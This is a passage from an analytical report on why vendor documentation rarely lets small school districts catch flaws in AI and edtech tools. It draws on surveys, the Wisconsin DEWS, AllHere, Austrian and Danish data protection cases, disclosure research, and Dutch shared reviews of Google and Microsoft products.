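CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) reports answers from 607 US districts, collected between January and early March 2026. CoSN is a professional association for school technology leaders. Among districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils, 78% had one to three IT staff. The hypothetical district of 2,000 pupils belongs to the next group, where 52% had six or fewer, so its single IT coordinator is low but not unusual staffing. IT staff also look after networks and laptops. Across all districts, 65% had too few staff for cybersecurity and 58% had too few to support the technology used in teaching.

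Most districts nevertheless had some procedure for checking products. When CoSN asked how they approved free tools, 86% described a process, most often a review by IT staff. It also asked whether they required vendors to supply information on five qualities: safety, evidence of effectiveness, accessibility, ease of use, and compatibility with other systems. Safety information was the most common requirement, at 55% (56% in the report's summary), while 41% required evidence of effectiveness and 31% required none of the five. The list did not include error rates or known limitations, so even a district that required all five might never ask how often a dropout predictor is wrong.

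Districts have also done more to regulate how people use AI than how districts choose it. By early 2026, 56% had updated their acceptable-use policies to cover generative AI, but only 19% had updated their policies on adopting teaching materials or technology. One respondent complained of cases in which "a supervisor or director purchased a technology and did not do any research".

These figures probably make small districts look better than they are, because technology leaders chose whether to answer, and a district without such a leader was less likely to reply. The figures are also self-assessments, and an earlier survey of 401 technology leaders, CoSN's *2025 National Student Data Privacy Report Part One* (2025), shows how much difference that can make. In summer 2024, 77% said their district had a process for vetting the privacy and security of online services, but only 55% said teachers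 knew about it and used it. Sixty-three percent were very or extremely concerned about understanding vendors' privacy and security practices.

When CoSN asked what prevented improvement, 60% named time, 60% staffing and 36% money. Most (73% or 78%; the report gives both figures) of the people responsible for pupils' privacy had job descriptions that did not mention it. Larger districts and those in richer areas tended to have stronger privacy programmes, although the size comparison included only 13 districts with 50,000 or more pupils.

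Bellwether (2025) surveyed 102 school system leaders in autumn 2024 and found that they struggled to vet AI tools because the products change so quickly. In CoSN's *Survey Highlights the Readiness, Realities and the Road Ahead for AI Usage*, 15% of respondents considered their IT staff completely unprepared for AI, and 8% considered them well prepared.

### What teachers know about checking AI

Even if an IT coordinator reads the instructions, teachers and counsellors have to recognise the flaw when it appears. For the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) report *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 US public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 about the 2024–25 school year. They found that 48% had received training from their school or district on its policies for teachers' use of AI, and fewer had learned how to deal with a faulty tool.

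| Topic covered in training | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| How to use AI tools effectively | 29% |
| General risks, such as bias and inaccuracy | 22% |
| How to monitor and check AI systems | 17% |
| What to do when a tool seems wrong or biased | 14% |

The same survey found that 24% of teachers had seen a vendor add AI automatically to a product they were already using. A district that checks documents only when it buys a product would not check them when a vendor adds AI later.

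In the CDT survey, 23% of teachers reported at least one of three events at their school that year: an AI system did not work as described, treated students unfairly, or damaged the community's trust. The share was 38% among teachers who used AI in many ways and 10% among those who used it in few ways or not at all. Teachers who use AI in more ways have more chances to see a failure, so this difference does not show that they are better at detecting one. Laird and colleagues do not report how the teachers learned of these events. A teacher can see a chatbot give a wrong answer without any documentation, but she could not learn a tool's error rate for newcomers this way.

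Schools in poorer areas had less training and guidance on AI. K-12 Dive reports that RAND, a US research organisation, found that 67% of low-poverty districts and 39% of high-poverty districts were training teachers on AI in autumn 2024, and that the overall share rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024. RAND's 2024 sample had about 300 districts, according to Education Week (2025). In RAND's data from 2023–24, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported having guidance on using AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools.

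Written policies have spread since then, but they do not always reach classrooms. CoSN found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines in early 2026. Around the same time, only 18% of more than 2,000 public school teachers polled by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation said that administrators had given them formal guidance on using AI tools for various classroom tasks, according to Semafor's *Teachers aren't getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026). Nearly half had received informal guidance. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the 61-point gap does not measure how often guidelines fail to reach teachers. But if a district's own rules fail to reach many teachers, a vendor's instructions are unlikely to reach more of them.

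### Wisconsin: a warning that stayed with the developer

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) closely resembles the hypothetical dropout tool, except that a state agency built it. The Department of Public Instruction launched it in 2012. The system used over 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, including race, family income and test scores, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, report that high school counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to consider first.

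The department gave schools a good deal of documentation, including a guide to interpreting and using the predictions and a large set of online resources, and helped to organise training in districts. But in 2021 its own analysts found that DEWS's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, made this public in April 2023 and reported that the department had not told the schools using DEWS.

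The reporter, Todd Feathers, requested data from the department instead of relying on a school to notice the problem. His public records request, *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, was for the number of pupils of each race at each risk level, by district, from 2012 to 2021. A counsellor could hardly have found the disparity alone, because she saw only her own pupils and would not know for years which of them had graduated. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of their pupils twice a year.

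The academic evaluation by Perdomo and colleagues, which seems at first to contradict the investigation, found that DEWS sorted pupils accurately by risk and was more accurate for non-white pupils than for white ones. About 97% of the pupils it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. However, seven in ten high-risk labels were false alarms if they are read as predictions that the pupil would not graduate on time.

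The racial findings can also be compatible. In 2019–20, about 94% of white pupils and 75% of Black pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose a tool flags 60 of 1,000 white pupils and 500 of 1,000 Black pupils, and flagged pupils in both groups have the same 70% graduation rate. The tool would then have flagged 42 of the 940 white pupils who graduate (4.5%) and 350 of the 750 Black pupils who graduate (46.7%). The false alarm rate, measured as the share of eventual graduates whom the tool flagged, is 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils. The real numbers of flagged pupils may have been quite different, but the example shows why one measure of accuracy by race is not enough, since a manual that reported only what happened to flagged pupils would make this tool look even-handed.

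It is less clear what a counsellor should have done with the warning. Discounting every Black pupil's score would have withheld help from some who needed it. She could have treated a flag as a reason to talk to the pupil, without repeating the label to teachers, who might then expect less of that pupil. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department defended DEWS as a way to change course in the present for pupils at risk. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) describes a student who, having just learned that the system used race, wondered whether all schools knew about these statistics.

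Schools also could not have learned from a manual whether DEWS helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared otherwise very similar pupils just above and below the cut-off between risk categories. Placing a pupil in the higher-risk category may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. The Markup had described the researchers' earlier findings more bluntly, as showing that DEWS had failed to raise graduation rates for high-risk pupils. The researchers also concluded that the state could choose pupils for help just as effectively using only information about their schools and districts. They needed nearly a decade of statewide records to reach these conclusions.

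The department had a log of how often people used the system, which US health officials lacked when they judged their hospital rule. About two-thirds of schools regularly logged on to see the predictions. This is good evidence that schools looked at the scores, but it does not show whether anyone read the guide. Of the four cases here, Wisconsin's best supports a duty to disclose known limitations, because the developer had already done the analysis and needed only to send it.

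### Los Angeles: assurances from a failing company

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, has far more staff than a district with one IT coordinator. In 2023 it agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years for Ed, a chatbot to give pupils and parents information about grades, attendance and other school matters. The district launched Ed in March 2024. Three months later AllHere put most of its employees on unpaid leave because of its finances, and the district switched the chatbot off.

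AllHere's former senior director of software engineering then described a second problem to The 74, an education news site. He said the chatbot included pupils' personal details in requests that did not need them, shared those requests with other companies, and sent many to servers abroad. He said this broke the district's privacy rules and that he had also reported it to the district's inspector general.

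The district had a contract and data rules, and could have asked for a diagram showing which companies received each kind of data. An accurate diagram would have shown the overseas servers. But a vendor can draw the system it promised instead of the one it built, and if the engineer was right, AllHere's system did not meet the district's requirements. The engineer knew about the problem because he had worked on the software, but someone at the district would have had to examine a sample of the chatbot's requests to find it.

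AI documentation would not have revealed AllHere's financial trouble. Neither Article 13 of the AI Act nor Colorado's statute requires a vendor to describe its finances, and the 31 source attributes for hospital software did not cover solvency. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that she had claimed revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000, and had exaggerated its list of school customers. These were statements to investors, so the charges do not establish what the district saw. Still, the district would probably have learned more about whether AllHere would survive from audited accounts and a few calls to other districts than from any model card.

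### Austria: schools without the answers

Two European cases involve ordinary school software, not AI tools, but they test a similar division of duties between customer and supplier. Under EU data protection law, a school or municipality that decides why and how to process pupils' data is the "controller" and must be able to explain the processing. A supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". The controller therefore needs to know what the processor does with the data.

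In June 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education, Microsoft's office software for schools. According to noyb, Microsoft referred questions about a pupil's data to the school, which could supply only the little information it held. In October 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated the right of access to personal data. It ordered the company to provide fuller information and to explain vague purposes such as "business modelling".

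The supplier's documents did not contain a full answer, so a school could not have solved this problem by reading them more carefully. An Austrian secondary school also could not easily have negotiated a better answer, because it is a small customer and Microsoft offers the same standard terms to a very large number of customers.

Some of the information was public, however. For its other complaint, noyb examined the cookies that the software had placed on a pupil's device and looked them up in Microsoft's documentation, which linked them to analysing user behaviour and to advertising. In January 2026 the authority ruled that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies unlawfully. The documentation helped noyb identify a risk, but noyb is a specialist organisation that had already inspected the software and knew which entries to look up.

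### Denmark: terms that nobody had analysed

In 2019, a father in Helsingør, Denmark, found the first sign of trouble when he learned that his son's school had given the boy a Google account and that the boy's name had appeared publicly on YouTube. He complained, and in 2021 the Danish data protection authority ordered the municipality to assess the risks of the Chromebooks and Google software its schools used. The authority found the resulting assessment inadequate, banned the processing of personal data with these products in July 2022, and suspended the ban that September while the municipality worked on the problems.

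The authority extended its examination to other municipalities and issued an order to 53 of them in January 2024. It found that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of Google's own purposes, such as improving its products and developing new features. The municipalities had accepted terms that allowed this. In the authority's view, they should have found out how the products used personal data before providing those products to schools.

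This failure differs from the Austrian one because the customer had enough information to ask the right question. Someone had to read the contract, recognise that product development served Google's purposes rather than the school's, and check whether Danish law on schools permitted it. That takes a lawyer who understands cloud software, and few municipalities would employ one to review classroom laptops. After the order, the municipalities' national association dealt with Google on behalf of them all, which gave them much more bargaining power than Helsingør had alone.

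The Danish authority also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, how much a customer must know about its suppliers' suppliers. The board answered in October 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. For the dropout tool, the list would include the vendor, the company behind the language model, the cloud host, and anyone else who handled pupils' records on their behalf. The coordinator could keep this list, but she would need the vendor to tell her who belonged on it and when it changed.

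### Where each case broke down

| Case | Relevant document | Who found the problem | Conditions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Internal analysis of false alarms by race, held by the state | The state's analysts; a reporter made it public | It did not reach schools |
| Los Angeles | Contract and privacy rules, held by the district | A former AllHere engineer; the company's collapse exposed its finances | Apparently accuracy, and relevance to solvency |
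| Austria | Microsoft's terms and technical pages, open to the school | A privacy organisation | Complete information did not exist in a form the school could use |
| Denmark | Google's terms, held by municipalities | A parent, then the regulator | Nobody at the municipalities understood the terms' legal effect and acted on it in time |

The entries for Los Angeles and Denmark are partly judgements. The public does not know everything that AllHere gave the district, and municipal staff may have understood Google's terms but thought they were lawful. Even so, no single reform would have prevented all four failures. A duty to disclose known limitations would have helped most in Wisconsin. Fuller documents would have helped in Austria, while Los Angeles needed tests of the vendor's claims and the Danish municipalities needed legal expertise.

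These deployers had problems despite their size. Los Angeles could afford specialists, and Wisconsin's schools had support from a state agency. A small district would have had the same problems with fewer people to deal with them, though none of the cases involves a small district reviewing an AI product alone. Three of the four cases are at least partly about what happened to pupils' data, and only Wisconsin's is about a predictive tool's errors.

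### The missing successes

Neither these cases nor the surveys report a school discovering a flaw in an AI tool by reading its vendor's documentation. The closest examples all involved more than a school reading a document. The Danish municipalities analysed Google's terms under a regulator's order. A university librarian found errors in vendors' accessibility reports by running her own scans. Dutch schools and universities have jointly had specialists review Google and Microsoft products.

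Schools that describe how they choose AI products tend to describe trials. Education Week (2026) reports that the Sumner district tested Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of them, and kept it. Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, reviews AI programs in two phases. A short trial can show whether teachers find a tool useful and whether it makes obvious mistakes, but it would probably include too few newcomers to show how often a predictor is wrong about them.

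As with the hospital labels, the lack of published successes is weak evidence that successes do not happen, because rejecting a product makes no news. Suppose 100 districts rejected a bad product after reading its instructions, while four bought one and failed publicly. Someone searching the news would find four failures and no successes. The four cases here came to light through a reporter, a former employee, a campaign group and a parent, all of whom had reasons to speak publicly. A district that turns a vendor down may prefer not to publish an accusation that the vendor could dispute.

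## Shorter, graded and machine-readable documents

A school without time to read a vendor's manual might still look at a letter grade or a one-page summary, or have software read the manual for it. Restaurants and app stores have widely tried grades and summaries, so the evidence comes from real purchases as well as laboratory experiments on formats.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows are the best-known success of mandated disclosure, but part of the evidence for them is now in doubt. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county passed an ordinance a month later, and from 16 January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a grade card for its window. Inspectors had already scored restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

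Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) later put the reduction at 13.1%.

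According to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the illness finding appeared, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified. The researchers had accepted it themselves until they began planning a trial of grades in and around Seattle. They then noticed that hospital admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and wondered why a fall had been so clear in Los Angeles.

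Jin and Leslie used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records for 1983 to 2009, along with data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report. The data showed that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit Southern California before the grades began. Cases then fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

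| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998, cases fell 41% in Orange County and 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found much the same apparent effect.

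Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to northern and central California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That could explain part of the fall after January 1998, but cases in both counties were falling before then. The health benefit is therefore unproven, though a modest one could easily go undetected in such erratic numbers.

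Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Research in San Francisco also suggests that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. Simple warnings shown when people are choosing can evidently influence both buyers and sellers. But a vendor, like a restaurant, could improve its grade without reducing the harm the grade is supposed to measure.

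### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to complete a privacy label, which lists in a standard format what data an app collects and why. Google introduced a similar label for Android apps in 2022. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps before Android had labels. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked users as for apps that did not. (Apple also began restricting tracking across apps in 2021, which may account for part of the fall.)

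The fall was smaller for popular, established apps, which Bian and colleagues attribute to a lack of close substitutes. A label would likewise help a district most before it signed a contract, when it could still choose another product.

Many of the labels that influenced these choices were probably wrong. Inspectors grade restaurants, but developers fill in their own privacy labels, and Apple has stated that it does not verify them. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent with their labels. The labels of 3,423 apps (67%) did not match, most often because they left something out. Education was among the categories where mismatches were common. The share for all apps may be lower, because Xiao and colleagues concentrated on apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. But in *Abandon All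 Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues ran almost 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented what they collected or shared.

Some developers did not know what their apps collected because they had built them with other companies' code. Xiao and colleagues found that code from Flurry, an analytics company, collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry's guidance did not tell developers to declare location data. They checked the guidance of 18 such suppliers and found that 14 gave inadequate, incorrect or vague guidance. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, also suggests that developers generally know what they collect themselves but may not account for third-party services. The vendor of the dropout tool similarly depends on the language model's developer. But not knowing what suppliers' code does only partly excuses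 app developers, since Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases.

### What a grade for school AI would measure

A coordinator could read a letter grade in seconds and understand it without knowing statistics. But it is hard to make the grade accurate and relevant to her district. Suppose graders give the dropout tool 95 out of 100 for privacy, 95 for overall accuracy and 50 for accuracy on pupils who arrive mid-year. The average is 80, perhaps a B, which hides the flaw. If the graders used the lowest score instead, the tool would fail, which would mislead a district where the flaw never appears.

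A predictor's error rate differs between districts, so grades would work better for qualities that are the same for every customer, such as how the vendor protects data, whether it has tested the tool on small districts, whether it reports errors by group and how quickly it announces updates. A district could use such a grade to choose a careful vendor, but it would still have to find out how well the tool worked on its own pupils.

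If vendors graded themselves, the grades would probably be as unreliable as privacy labels. An outside body would be more credible, but it would need consistent graders. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study that concluded New York's restaurant inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable. Grades could also go out of date quickly. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, but a software vendor can change its product at any time. Each grade would therefore have to name a version and expire when the vendor replaced that version.

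### A summary on top of the technical file

Layered documentation gives each kind of reader a different amount of detail. A superintendent might get one page, counsellors a short guide to the scores, the IT coordinator the full instructions, and specialists the technical file. This would help with delivery, reading and understanding, because nobody would have to search a long manual for the part they need.

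Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology report *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*. They found mixed support for the idea that documentation improves how organisations manage AI. Winecoff and Bogen recommend that organisations first assess realistically how much documentation they can produce, then identify what their main readers need, put the essential details first, and check regularly whether the documents achieve their purpose. They acknowledge that several tailored documents may serve readers better than one general document but are harder to maintain.

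App stores show how serious the maintenance problem can be, because an app's label is in effect a summary of its privacy policy. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies between label and policy for about 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2024) examined 474,669 iPhone apps and found that about 228,000 had policies suggesting that the apps linked more data to users than their labels disclosed.

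*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that over 90% of 6,051 Android apps had at least one inconsistency between their label and their policy. Mistakes by the language model used to read the policies could greatly inflate that figure, because the study made 28 comparisons for each app. If the model made mistakes in 5% of comparisons, independently of one another, 76% of consistent apps would appear to have at least one inconsistency (1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76). Such mistakes less easily explain the study's other main result, that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed. The disagreements came mainly from labels that left out something in the policy.

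If school vendors wrote summaries this carelessly, a superintendent could read that a tool suits all pupils even though page 30 of the manual warns against using it for newcomers. Vendors could reduce this risk by generating every layer of the documentation from one master record, so that any correction would appear in all of them.

### Cards for a use or a single decision

Developers write most model cards without knowing what a customer will use the model for. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes software from IBM Research that starts with a description of a planned use and a list of 24 types of AI risk. The software searches the web for evidence that each risk applies to that use, then produces a card listing the relevant risks, with sources. A school district could make such a card for dropout prediction even if the vendor had written no documentation.

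Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 200 risks from recorded AI incidents and on 120 invented pairings of a use with an unrelated risk. It recognised 196 of the real risks but accepted 33 of the unrelated ones. An ordinary language model did about as well (199 and 32), though it often cited sources that did not exist. When the researchers asked instead whether a risk did not apply, LITMUS accepted 11 unrelated risks, compared with 55 for the ordinary model, but missed 23 of the real ones.

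LITMUS wrongly dismissed poor performance as a relevant risk for Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after its model predicted prices badly. LITMUS based this conclusion on research showing that house-price models can be very accurate. Tirupathi and colleagues also warn that the most important risk may be one that has never happened and does not appear in the literature. The test used incidents that were already public, so it probably overstates how well LITMUS anticipates new failures. For the dropout tool, LITMUS might well list "unfair discrimination" but would be unlikely to discover how one vendor's software counts absences.

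*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation card for each decision. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant and tells her that more savings would have changed the result. With a complicated model, this advice can fail if she saves even more or changes jobs, although she may reasonably assume that it will still hold. In one example, the card states that the advice holds for any savings above a given amount as long as she does not open a current account, but may fail if her job or number of dependants changes. The provider must work out mathematically which statements are true, so the applicant does not need to know how the algorithm behaves.

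On the counsellor's Monday list, such a card might read, "High risk because of 70 recorded absences. With fewer than 20, the score would be low, whatever her marks." The card would not detect the error, but a counsellor who knew that the pupil had arrived in January might realise that 70 absences were impossible and that the score depended entirely on them. The card would reach the right person when she needed it, which few other proposals achieve. The counsellor would still need time to think about each name, and the vendor would have to calculate reliable limits, such as the 20 absences here, which might not exist if the model is too erratic.

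### A page for the district

The hypothetical district needs to know how the tool fails on pupils like its own, how to check this, when to stop using the scores and whom to call. A vendor that knew about the newcomer flaw could put all of this in a few lines:

- The tool counts days before enrolment as absences. In our tests it wrongly flagged 20 of 30 pupils who arrived mid-year.
- To see whether this affects your school, enter an invented pupil who enrolled in January and has missed no days since. If she appears on the high-risk list, it does.
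- Do not use scores for pupils enrolled for less than a term. After every update, repeat the test before using any scores, and switch the tool off if the result has become worse.
- Report problems to the support engineer named below, who will reply within two working days. This page describes version 4.2.

The coordinator could read this in about half a minute at 250 words a minute. Article 13 of the AI Act would require only some of it.

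| On the district's page | In Article 13 |
|---|---|
| Known failures on pupils like its own | Circumstances that could reduce accuracy; results for specific groups only "when appropriate" |
| A test that staff can run | Not required |
| When to stop using the scores | Human oversight measures, but no explicit threshold for stopping |
| Whom to call | The vendor's contact details, but no deadline for a reply |

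The page is more likely than Article 13's list to get someone to act, because three of its four lines are instructions to staff. Having to print "20 of 30" might also prompt the vendor to fix the flaw. But a vendor that never tested the tool on newcomers would leave that line out, making the page shorter and more reassuring. If the page had a fixed heading for each group of pupils, and vendors had to write "not tested" where that applied, schools could see the gap.

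### Documents that software can read

Software could also read some of the documentation. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a system card that developers update as they find and fix problems. They also want developers to start publishing system cards in a form that software can process. Each safety problem would get an identification number, as security flaws in ordinary software already do.

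If the vendor registered the newcomer flaw in this way, the district's software could check the entry against its list of installed products overnight and alert the coordinator the next morning. This would help the information reach her, including updates she might otherwise miss. However, a security flaw usually affects everyone with the same version, whereas the newcomer flaw depends on the attendance system. The vendor would therefore have to describe in the entry when the flaw appears, or coordinators would receive many irrelevant warnings and start to ignore the relevant ones too.

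Language models can read ordinary documents without waiting for a standard format. Research on privacy policies gives some idea of how well they do it. Khatun and Bello checked their model's results by hand for 100 apps. About 91% of the data types it identified as collected were in the policies, and it found 93% of those the policies mentioned. For data sharing, the figures were 90% and 92%. Silva and colleagues tested their system on policies that legal experts had labelled. When it classified a paragraph as being about sharing data with other companies, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 66% of such paragraphs.

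For a school, missed warnings are worse than false alarms, because the coordinator can check an alarm against the manual but won't know what the summary left out. If a manual contained ten important warnings and a tool had an independent 93% chance of finding each, it would find all ten only 48% of the time. Both studies used small models, including one from 2024, so current models would probably miss less. Even the older models might find more warnings than a coordinator who didn't open the manual.

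Even if delivery, reading and understanding were certain, the chance of oversight in the earlier illustration would rise from about 2% to only 27% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). Documents could still be missing, inaccurate or irrelevant, and people could still fail to act.

Privacy disclosures often leave out information. Silva and colleagues examined the code of mobile games for places where it could request sensitive data, such as location or financial details. The privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of these potential requests, and the labels disclosed only 36.4%. Some of the code may never run, so the real gaps could be smaller. Still, a tool that read every policy perfectly might miss about a third of the potential requests. *AVP-Inspect* found that in 63.1% of label violations, the label did not mention the type of data at all.

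Software can detect some omissions if it has a checklist. A language model could compare the instructions with Article 13. Article 13 does not mention pupils who arrive mid-year, but if someone added them to the checklist, the model could also report that the instructions contain no results for them and draft an email asking the vendor for those results. If the vendor replied that it had tested the tool on such pupils and found no problem, the model could not verify this from the documents. Someone would have to enter the invented pupil into the tool and look at her score.

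## Shared reviewers, purchase conditions and duties that do not depend on reading

A shared reviewer can examine a product once for many deployers, so schools do not need their own staff to test it. The best-documented examples are two Dutch cooperatives that review widely used software for their members. SIVON serves primary and secondary schools, and SURF serves universities and research institutions.

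### The Dutch review of Google

EU law requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they handle personal data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. Dutch school boards have this duty too, but few could analyse a product as complicated as Google Workspace for Education, a set of email, document and classroom tools. In 2021, 52% of Dutch primary schools and 36% of secondary schools used it, as Nas and Terra reported in *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (2021). Privacy Company, the consultancy where both were advisers, carried out the assessment.

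The table follows Nas and Terra up to July 2021 and the European Commission's *Recent developments in data protection and safeguarding privacy in digital education* (2024) after that.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Privacy Company completed an assessment for two universities and found ten high risks |
| February 2021 | After months of talks, Google had resolved two of them |
| May 2021 | The Dutch data protection authority warned schools to stop using the product by the new school year unless Google resolved the rest |
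| July 2021 | Google agreed to a package of changes, with a final deadline of December 2022 |
| December 2022 | Google delivered its documentation, but a check found that six of nine risks remained |
| Summer 2023 | After a new ultimatum, a further check found that Google had dealt with eight of the nine |
| Early 2024 | The reviewers closed the last one, on data transfers abroad; Google had also dealt with five new risks |

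Several of the risks concerned diagnostic data, the records that software keeps of how each person uses it. Google had reserved the right to use these records for 17 purposes, and could change the list. It agreed to use them for only three: providing and improving the service, fixing faults and security threats, and installing updates. It also promised a tool that would let administrators compare its documentation with the data it had stored.

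The shared reviewer's check in December 2022 required specialists, who found that two-thirds of the risks remained. Without it, a school that relied on Google's promises would probably have assumed that the company had kept them by the deadline.

Google had much stronger reasons to answer the Dutch negotiators than one school. *How the Netherlands Is Taming Big Tech* (Singer, New York Times, January 2023) quotes Sjoera Nas on how technology companies first reacted: "So what? You're the Netherlands. You don't matter." They changed their minds when they realised the same law applied across the EU, a market of 450 million people. A company that passed the review could also sell to Dutch schools and ministries under a collective agreement, and show the result to regulators elsewhere.

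The regulator's warning seems to have mattered most. Talks alone had resolved two risks in about seven months, while Google agreed to measures on the others within six weeks of the warning. The schools' threat to leave was weak. *Afhankelijkheid en autonomie ten opzichte van bigtech-dienstverlening in het funderend onderwijs* (De Moor, Boiten and colleagues, 2025) found that Dutch school boards were unlikely to switch from Google or Microsoft on their own, partly because they lacked the expertise and staff. No other supplier offered a complete replacement.

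### What the schools still had to do

The agreement removed the high risks only for schools that accepted the new contract, changed the software's settings and assessed any risks specific to their own use. Nas and Terra's checklist covers several pages and includes blocking direct use of YouTube from school accounts and turning off a long list of data-sharing options in the Chrome browser. An IT coordinator would have to find time to follow these instructions, but could do so without understanding the legal analysis behind them.

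It is unclear how many schools take the required measures. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has its own shared assessment of Google's product, with measures that every school using it must take. In a written parliamentary answer (De Roo and Demir, 2026, *Expertenwerkgroep gegevensbescherming in onderwijs*), the education minister said that the Flemish regulator had asked some 30 schools whether they had taken these measures, but she did not give the results.

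Agreements with suppliers also do not automatically extend to other countries, even those under the same EU law. Norway's association of local authorities translated the Dutch assessment and began a national one. It planned to complete about 80% of the work centrally and leave the rest to the municipalities, the smallest of which have fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. That division would suit a small school district if someone there could do the remaining 20%.

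### Microsoft Copilot and the limits of a privacy review

SURF has also reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. In December 2024 it advised against using Copilot for the time being because the assessment had found four high risks. The assessment covered only staff and adult students, according to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024), so it did not settle whether children could use Copilot.

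Microsoft then made or announced changes, and in September 2025 SURF revised its verdict. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were that Copilot could generate inaccurate information about people, and that Microsoft kept some usage records for 18 months. SURF allowed limited use on the condition that institutions wrote a policy on generative AI, blocked Copilot's access to Bing search, and monitored the quality of work produced with it. SURF also asked them to pass on complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would let the reviewer find patterns of failure that no single institution could see.

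According to Microsoft's own account, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. That September the University of Twente announced a trial with 250 staff, according to *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026).

These revisions give a school an outsider's current opinion on whether to use the product, which a vendor's manual rarely offers. But the opinion mainly concerns personal data. The Dutch government's supplier management office, which worked with SURF on Copilot, also began to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights. Gemeente.nu's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) reports that the office paused this assessment because this kind of AI needed additional evaluation methods. A similar review of the dropout tool could establish who receives pupils' records.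 It would find the newcomer flaw only if the reviewers also tested the tool on records from districts where the flaw appears.

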